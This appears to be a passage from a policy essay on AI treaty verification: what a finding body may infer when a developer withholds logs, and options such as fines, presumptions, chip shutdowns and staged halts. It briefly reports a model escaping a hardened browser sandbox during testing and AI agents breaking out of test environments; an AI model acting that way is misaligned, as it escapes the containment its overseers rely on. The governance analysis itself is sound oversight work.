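AI companies already act on less than proof when they judge their own models. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, then in development, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It tightened security around the model and paused internal work on it that did not yet meet the new requirements, though it did not announce that Astra had reached that level.

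OpenAI took that step on 1 September, after 25 days of further testing. Astra had scored 100% on a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because those flaws might have appeared in its training data, OpenAI built another test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, a widely used program for running code in web browsers. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protective sandbox and gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user's account.

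The argument for letting outsiders apply a similar rule is that the developer, unlike the finding body, can remove the doubt. A company that restricts its own model because it can't exclude a crossing can hardly object in principle when others want precautions for the same reason. And if the company can clear itself by showing its logs to a neutral expert, it seems fair to make it bear the consequences of doubt.

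OpenAI had strong test results in August and was unsure how to classify them, whereas a finding body that meets a refusal is unsure because it has no results. The body could not rule out a crossing by any developer that kept silent, including one with a modest model and strict lawyers. A rule that treats the threshold as crossed unless a crossing can be ruled out would therefore make every refusal conclusive, whatever its likelihood ratio. The consequences for OpenAI were also milder. Its framework calls for halting development at the Critical level until the company has specified adequate safeguards, but by 1 September OpenAI considered its safeguards good enough to release Astra. Under the hypothetical agreement, a finding would stop the training.

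OpenAI's practice therefore supports a more limited rule. If independent evidence already points to a crossing, a body that cannot rule one out could ask for temporary precautions while it investigates, and make a formal finding only on stronger evidence. The precedent may not last even for that purpose. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting its framework in August. News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that on 30 November the company proposed industry-wide capability limits, under which developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before building more powerful systems. Such limits would put the burden of proof on developers and make an adverse inference largely unnecessary.

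The practice also lets a finding body ask precisely whether, and on what date, a company's internal safety group concluded that it could not rule out a crossing. At OpenAI, that group is the Safety Advisory Group, which oversees the framework and makes recommendations to the company's leaders. Answering the question would reveal almost nothing useful to a rival. A company that had signed a statement denying any crossing but refused to answer would be in a much weaker position than one that withheld its test transcripts.

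### Objections to inferring a crossing

A rival government could ask for something it knows the developer will refuse, such as the model's weights, and then cite the refusal as proof. The governments most eager to investigate a developer would often be its competitors' governments. Scher and colleagues' draft would support separate verification efforts by the United States and China, so each would be checking the other. A panel that applied Bayes' rule would give little weight to a refusal that compliant developers would also make. If 98% of developers that crossed the threshold would refuse to hand over their weights, and so would 95% of the others, a refusal moves the probability of a crossing from 50% to about 51%. This protects the developer only if the panel reasons this way, and a public refusal could damage a company before the panel rules. An agreement could require the finding body's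 own staff to draft every request, and forbid any inference unless they had first tried the least intrusive request that would answer the question.

Developers would also object that the law protects trade secrets and that a halt would punish them for using that protection. Greenberg and Lautenschlager reply that an inference is evidence and not a sanction, but the developer would still lose its training run. The objection is sound if the agreement gives developers a right to withhold trade secrets, because that right would mean little if using it led to a halt. In that case the agreement should follow the IBA Rules and bar the inference whenever the body accepts the confidentiality claim, even though some developers that crossed the threshold would escape a halt. The objection is much weaker if the body rejected the claim because it had offered a safe way to disclose the data.

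Developers sometimes give up secrecy for safety. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's perplexity figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but thought the need for common measures mattered more. But OpenAI chose what to publish, so its decision doesn't show that an innocent developer would readily disclose its compute logs.

A company might say that it has a policy of refusing every outside request. If it does refuse them all, its refusal is not evidence that it crossed the threshold. The body making the finding should check the policy against the company's conduct, and should give little weight to a policy the company adopted after learning of the inquiry. Anthropic and OpenAI have both shown internal records to METR, so neither could claim to refuse every outside request.

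A developer could still claim that METR differs from an international panel. Under its agreement for the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR understood informally that the company would check only for confidential material, and changed none of its conclusions. A company might reasonably open its records on those terms but refuse a panel that could publish freely and order a halt. Past openness to a friendly reviewer therefore weakens a company's claim to a uniform policy but does not disprove it.

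The most serious objection is that concluding from a refusal that the threshold was crossed can take a chain of inferences. The finding body might infer that the logs are unfavourable, that they are unfavourable about computation rather than, say, a security failure, that the chips averaged more than 38.6% of peak speed, and that all the chips worked on one model. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole chain is only 41% likely. The remedy is to replace inferences with evidence wherever possible. If the engineer's testimony and the power data made the last two steps practically certain, the probability would rise to 64%.

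Repeated refusals can also be overcounted. A company might withhold its logs, then its training recipe, then its test transcripts, all on the same legal advice. Applying a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to each refusal would raise the probability of a crossing from 50% to 77%. But if the advice explains all three refusals, the second and third add no evidence, and the probability should stay at 60%, the figure after the first refusal.

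The finding body could also count the same suspicion twice by letting it influence the initial estimate. American analysts made this mistake when their belief that Iraq was armed shaped how they read the movements of its tanker trucks. If investigators accept the engineer's 40% over the average of 36% because the company is secretive, they have already counted the refusal in their estimate. The finding body could guard against this by recording its estimate, and the evidence for it, before it sends the company any request.

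## What other consequences could a treaty attach to a refusal?

To draw an adverse inference, the finding body has to judge how likely it is that a developer withholding evidence crossed the trigger. A treaty could remove the need for this judgement by fixing the consequence of a refusal in advance. European law, sport and proposals for AI treaties already contain models for this. They differ in how much they establish about whether the developer crossed the trigger, and in how much they harm a developer that never did.

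| Consequence | Existing model | What it establishes about a crossing | What an innocent developer loses by refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fine | EU AI Act, Article 101 | Nothing | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
| The same sanction as for a crossing | World Anti-Doping Code, Article 2.3 | Nothing | As much as a guilty developer would |
| A rebuttable presumption | EU Product Liability Directive, Article 10 | A crossing, until the developer disproves it | Its training run, unless it can produce proof |
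| Chips switched off | Draft agreement by Scher and colleagues | Nothing | All use of the chips, including for customers |
| Pressure in stages | Proposal by Baker and colleagues | More at each stage, if the developer cooperates | Little at first, then a pause or part of a penalty |

### Punishing the refusal itself

Article 91 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model for the technical documents it must keep, and for any other information needed to assess the provider's compliance with the Act. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose, deadline and the possible fines. If the answers are insufficient, Article 92 lets the Commission test the model, if necessary with access to the source code. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider that ignores a request, answers it misleadingly or denies access to the model, up to 3%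 of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It does not have to show that the missing documents would have revealed a violation.

These powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first requests from the Commission's AI Office to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August and describes two sets. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside testing and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

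It is not quite clear whether the companies had to reply. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". For some AI systems the Office supervises, a simple request creates no duty to respond. But Article 91 requires model providers to supply what the Commission requests, so a refusal would probably have been punishable whatever the title. The larger companies replied, according to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

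In further questions on 6 November, the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times their models had broken out of test environments and which of these incidents had affected Europe. Virkkunen told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, as the Act requires, but that the Commission still had no overall picture, partly because companies did not always know what their own agents were doing. A penalty for refusing cannot produce information that the developer doesn't have.

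The replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

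The Commission may not have jurisdiction over these incidents. The Act exempts some pre-market research, and Constantin (2026), in *AI must remain under human direction*, reports that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the companies might have failed in their duty to assess risks during internal research. An agreement on training would have to state explicitly whether it covers pre-market research, because its triggers concern unreleased models.

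A fine for refusing establishes only that the developer did not answer, but its size affects which developers refuse. Suppose a developer has annual sales of $50 billion, so that the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. It expects to lose $200 million from leaks if it shows its logs to a neutral expert, and a halt would cost it $5 billion. If it never crossed the trigger, it opens its logs, because that costs less than the fine. If it did cross, it pays the fine and keeps training. The finding body could then be fairly sure that any developer that paid had crossed, but it could not act on that knowledge if the treaty had no other sanction. If disclosure cost $2 billion instead, innocent developers would also pay the fine, and the body could infer nothing from payment.

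Anti-doping rules remove the incentive to refuse by punishing a refusal as severely as a positive test. Under Article 2.3 of the World Anti-Doping Code, an athlete who refuses to give a sample after proper notice, without "compelling justification", commits a violation, and the tribunal does not have to decide whether the athlete took anything. In the 2021 edition, which applies until the end of 2026, the usual ban is four years, the same as for deliberately using a substance such as an anabolic steroid. An athlete who can show that a failure to give a sample was unintentional gets two years.

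The case of the Chinese swimmer Sun Yang shows how the anti-doping rule treats an athlete who has a reason for objecting. During a test at his home in 2018, he challenged the testers' credentials, and a security guard broke the container of his blood sample with a hammer. The Court of Arbitration for Sport held in 2020 that he could have raised his objection and left the intact samples with the testers. A Swiss court set that award aside over doubts about an arbitrator's impartiality, but a second tribunal banned him for four years and three months. An AI agreement could likewise let a developer object to a request only after depositing a sealed copy of its logs with a neutral custodian. This would preserve the logs during the dispute, and nobody would read them until the finding body had ruled.

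A treaty could copy the anti-doping penalty by halting a refusing developer's training for as long as if it had crossed the trigger. A developer that had crossed it would then gain nothing by refusing. But an innocent athlete who takes a test gives up a few minutes and some privacy, and the sample is useless to a competitor, while a developer's logs would be useful to its competitors. The rule would be fair to developers only if they could comply without a serious risk to their secrets. Athletes also accept the Code as a condition of competing, while a treaty would normally bind a developer only through its government.

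### Presuming the disputed fact

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 covers people harmed by defective products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Articles 9 and 10 govern how courts deal with withheld evidence.

1. The injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible.
2. The court orders the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it has. The order may cover only what is necessary and proportionate, and the court must take trade secrets into account and can order measures to protect them.
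3. If the defendant does not disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.
4. The defendant may rebut the presumption.

The injured person still has to prove the damage, and in most cases also that the defect caused it. The court in step 3 has no discretion, whereas an arbitral tribunal "may" draw an inference from a refusal. Like arbitral practice, the Directive requires some evidence before the refusal counts.

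The European Commission proposed a similar rule for AI in 2022. Under Article 3 of its draft AI Liability Directive, a court could order the provider of a high-risk AI system to disclose evidence about it. If the provider disobeyed in a damages claim, the court would presume the breach of duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the draft because it saw no prospect of agreement among the EU's lawmakers.

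The withdrawn text is the better model for an agreement with two triggers, because it ties the presumption to the subject of the missing evidence. If a developer withheld its compute logs, the finding body would presume that it had crossed the computation trigger, but would make no presumption about research speed.

How often such a presumption would be wrong depends on what counts as plausible. Suppose the finding body may ask for logs once a crossing is 30% likely. At the refusal rates assumed earlier, refusing to send copies raises that probability to about 39%, so the presumption would be wrong about 61 of every 100 developers who refuse. Refusing protected disclosure raises it to about 79%, so the presumption would be wrong about 21 of every 100. The Directive's protections for trade secrets therefore make the presumption more accurate as well as shielding the defendant.

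An innocent developer can rebut the presumption by producing its logs, so the presumption burdens it no more than disclosure would. But a developer that has no records cannot rebut it. In a product case, the defendant may have insurance and a higher court can order the money returned, whereas a developer cannot recover the months lost to a mistaken halt.

Article 10(4) of the Directive contains a second presumption that does not depend on a refusal. If a claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the case even after disclosure, particularly because the technology is complex, the court must presume a defect or causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The Directive's preamble lists machine learning as an example of such technology. A similar rule would suit the research-speed trigger, since METR could not settle whether it had been crossed even with Anthropic's data. The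 rule would still require evidence that a crossing was likely, which a finding body without access would rarely have.

Article II of the draft AI treaty by Scher and colleagues provides that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be trying to create superintelligence. That presumption concerns the developer's purpose, and somebody must first establish that the developer exceeded a limit. None of the draft's 15 articles lets the authorities conclude from missing records that a training run was too large. Baker and colleagues come closer in a footnote, where they mention presuming a violation from a refusal. They add that an agreement could define the refusal itself as a procedural violation. The footnote does not state what other evidence the presumption would need, or how a developer could rebut it.

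### Switching off chips that nobody can check

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty has less need for an adverse inference because it makes permission to train depend on access. A state must report every training run above 10²² FLOP before it starts, and provide the training code, the data and an estimate of the total computation. If the inspectors do not get enough access to the data, the treaty's technical body can refuse permission. Inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. The draft also limits further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect to 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of its limit for new runs.

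The draft controls hardware in the same way. Any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Under Article VII(3), if the technical body decides that its methods cannot give enough assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, the owner must power them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. The technical body does not have to find that anyone broke a rule or refused a request, so an unreliable sensor design can also lead to a shutdown.

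The advantage of this rule is that a developer gains nothing by withholding its logs, because uncertainty is enough to stop the training. But it could cost an innocent developer a lot of money. The hypothetical inquiry involves 100,000 chips, each about as fast as an H100. At $2 an hour per chip, a price Baker and colleagues use in one of their estimates, 30 days without power would waste about $144 million of computing capacity. Customers would also lose the models that ran on those chips, although the draft is meant to let existing models stay in use. Halting only training would avoid this, but inspectors would have to be able to tell training from other work, and Article VII(3) applies when they can't.

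Requiring unmonitored chips to be switched off would also affect many cooperative developers at first. Scher and colleagues expect that inspectors would have to be physically present, or the chips switched off, until remote monitoring matured, which they think could take several years. During that period, the number of inspectors would partly determine how many cooperative developers' clusters could operate.

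The procedures around the power-off rule give the two leading countries a good deal of protection. Any party may ask for a challenge inspection of a suspected site, but the Executive Council must approve it. The Council initially consists of the United States and China and decides by consensus, so each could block an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of its Executive Council vote against it within 12 hours. If the Council approves an inspection under the power-off rule, the host country must grant access within 24 hours, and other countries may watch the site in the meantime. Both sides must accept the inspectors, and no country has to admit more than 20 such inspections a year.

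The dispute procedure has the same weakness. A state that suspects a breach notifies the other state, which must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. If that does not settle the matter, the complaining state can ask the Council to rule. The Council can order more monitoring, make a country give up chips or call for sanctions, but again only by consensus. Each Council member can also veto the technical body's decisions, and nothing in the draft exempts an order to switch off chips. The default halt would therefore be most reliable against countries that are not on the Council.

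If the procedures do not resolve a case, Article XII lets states take "protective actions" against anyone whom "credible evidence" shows to be pursuing superintelligence in breach of the agreement. These include cyber sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The draft does not specify whether a refusal can be credible evidence. Scher and colleagues cite the 1998 bombing of Iraq as a precedent. It followed Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors, but Iraq had already destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile. An agreement that allows force should therefore state that a refusal alone does not justify it.

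### Raising the pressure in stages

Baker and colleagues propose a more gradual response for investigators whose findings are ambiguous. They list five options in roughly increasing order of severity.

1. **Request clarification.** A permanent commission of experts from both sides, like those that some arms control treaties have set up, could clear up misunderstandings early.
2. **Focus the investigation.** Inspectors apply their usual methods more intensively to the suspicious site, people or workload.
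3. **Use more intrusive checks.** With the developer's cooperation, tests report more than yes or no, and more people read the records directly. At the extreme, outside inspectors read the developer's code.
4. **Order a precautionary pause.** The developer switches off some or all of its chips during the investigation.
5. **Impose part of a penalty.** The enforcing states apply a reduced penalty, or apply the full one with some probability.

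A focused investigation can improve the evidence with modest extra work. If inspectors check a training run by repeating random segments of it, repeating 300 segments instead of 60 would make them about as likely to catch a developer that falsified 1% of the run as they were to catch one that falsified 5%. In a run of 10,000 segments, they would still repeat only 3% of the work. Baker and colleagues add that the expense of a focused investigation gives developers a reason to keep good records to avoid one.

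The first three steps depend on the developer's cooperation, so a developer that refuses everything could use them to stall. Such a process could be slow. In its inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, the European Commission had not opened formal proceedings more than three months after its first requests, although the companies were replying. The run in the hypothetical lasted only 30 days, so each step would need a short deadline, and missing one would have to move the case to the next step automatically. The first deadline could be the five days that Scher and colleagues allow for an explanation.

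If the enforcing states act only when they are nearly certain of a breach, a developer can commit a series of small, ambiguous breaches without ever being penalized. Partial penalties, set in proportion to the evidence, would deter this, which is the reason Baker and colleagues give for them.

Scaling the penalty to the probability of a crossing would not reduce total error. Suppose the penalty for a proven crossing is a 12-month ban on training, and that 100 developers each have a 60% probability of having crossed. Banning them all for 12 months would impose 480 undeserved months on the 40 innocent developers. Banning them all for 7.2 months, 60% of the full penalty, would impose 288 undeserved months on the innocent developers and spare the 60 guilty ones 288 months they deserved, for a total error of 576 months. Every developer receives the wrong penalty under the proportionate rule, but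 each mistake is smaller, so an innocent developer is more likely to survive it.

### When is a temporary halt worth its cost?

A precautionary pause may have to begin before anyone knows whether the developer crossed the trigger. The agreement could leave the decision to the finding body's discretion, or it could turn the earlier comparison between a mistaken halt and a missed crossing into a fixed rule. Let p be the probability that the developer crossed, W the cost of a mistaken halt and M the cost of a missed crossing. A halt is the cheaper choice when its expected cost, (1 − p) × W, is lower than the expected cost of letting the training continue, p × M. That is the case when:

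p > W / (W + M)

If a missed crossing is four times as bad as a wrong halt, the threshold is 20%. The next table applies this threshold to developers with different starting probabilities, using the two likelihood ratios from earlier examples.

| Probability before the request | After a refusal to send copies (ratio of 1.5) | After a refusal of protected disclosure (ratio of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7%, no halt | 32%, halt |
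| 10% | 14%, no halt | 50%, halt |
| 20% | 27%, halt | 69%, halt |

With a ratio of 9, a refusal would justify a temporary halt for any developer whose starting probability was above about 2.7%. A body could meet that threshold with little more than proof that the developer owns a large cluster. Such a halt would not conflict with the WTO's ruling in the Canadian paper case, which concerned final determinations, but whether it was justified would depend almost entirely on the quality of the offer of protected disclosure.

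The rule favours halts even more strongly when the developer can end one by opening its logs. An innocent developer would then choose the cheaper of the halt and the disclosure, so W is the smaller cost. If the halt would cost $5 billion, a missed crossing $20 billion and protected disclosure $200 million, the threshold falls from 20% to about 1%. This argument holds only if the logs exist, they can settle the question and the body reads them promptly. It works fairly well for computation. For research speed, an innocent developer might open everything and still wait months for a decision, so W is the full cost of the halt.

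John Kaplan, an American law professor, derived essentially the same formula for criminal trials in 1968. Laurence Tribe replied in 1971 that people who use numbers tend to neglect considerations that are hard to measure, and that a legal system damages its authority by announcing how many innocent people it is willing to convict. His second objection has less force here because a temporary halt is not a conviction and the developer can often end it. His first is serious because lost profits are easy to estimate, while the harm from a model that has crossed the trigger is a guess, so a panel might give that harm too little weight.

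The rule might also halt too many developers. If M stands for human extinction and is a million times W, the threshold is about one in a million, and the finding body would have to halt every developer with a large cluster, including those that had opened all their logs. Refusing would then make no difference, and the rule would amount to a general ban on training. States that hold this view would do better to negotiate such a ban openly, as Scher and colleagues propose, than to reach it through a rule about evidence.

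Even if states accepted the formula, they would disagree about how bad each error is. A state that considers a missed crossing as bad as a wrong halt would have a threshold of 50%, while one that considers it 19 times as bad would have a threshold of 5%. Letting the panel choose the ratio in each case would invite a political fight over every inquiry. The negotiators could instead settle the ratio once, write the resulting percentage into the agreement and review it at fixed intervals.

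The formula also assumes that halting one developer prevents the harm. If a rival would cross the same trigger a few months later, the halt achieves only a delay. If that delay prevents a quarter of the expected harm, then in the example where M was four times W, the effective M would equal W and the threshold would rise from 20% to 50%. A halt is easiest to justify when the agreement covers all the leading developers, so that none can overtake another during a pause.

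Temporary halts may also last longer than intended. If an investigation makes no progress, officials have little reason to lift the halt, since they would take the blame if the developer later turned out to have crossed. Trade law deals with a similar problem in dumping cases. An authority may impose provisional duties before its final decision, but only after a preliminary finding of dumping and harm, no sooner than 60 days into the case, and normally for no more than four months. If the final decision clears the exporters, the authority must refund the duties. Scher and colleagues use a shorter limit for one emergency power. The head of the technical body may change a computation threshold immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Council approves it.

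An AI agreement could combine these ideas by letting a halt expire after 30 days unless the finding body renewed it on new evidence. A continued refusal is not new evidence if the same legal advice explains it, so a developer could stay silent for 30 days and then resume training. The drafters could prevent that by pausing the 30-day period while the developer rejected a reasonable offer of protected disclosure. The time limit would still apply in full to a developer that accepted the offer, and the states that asked for the halt could compensate it if its logs showed that it had stayed below the trigger.
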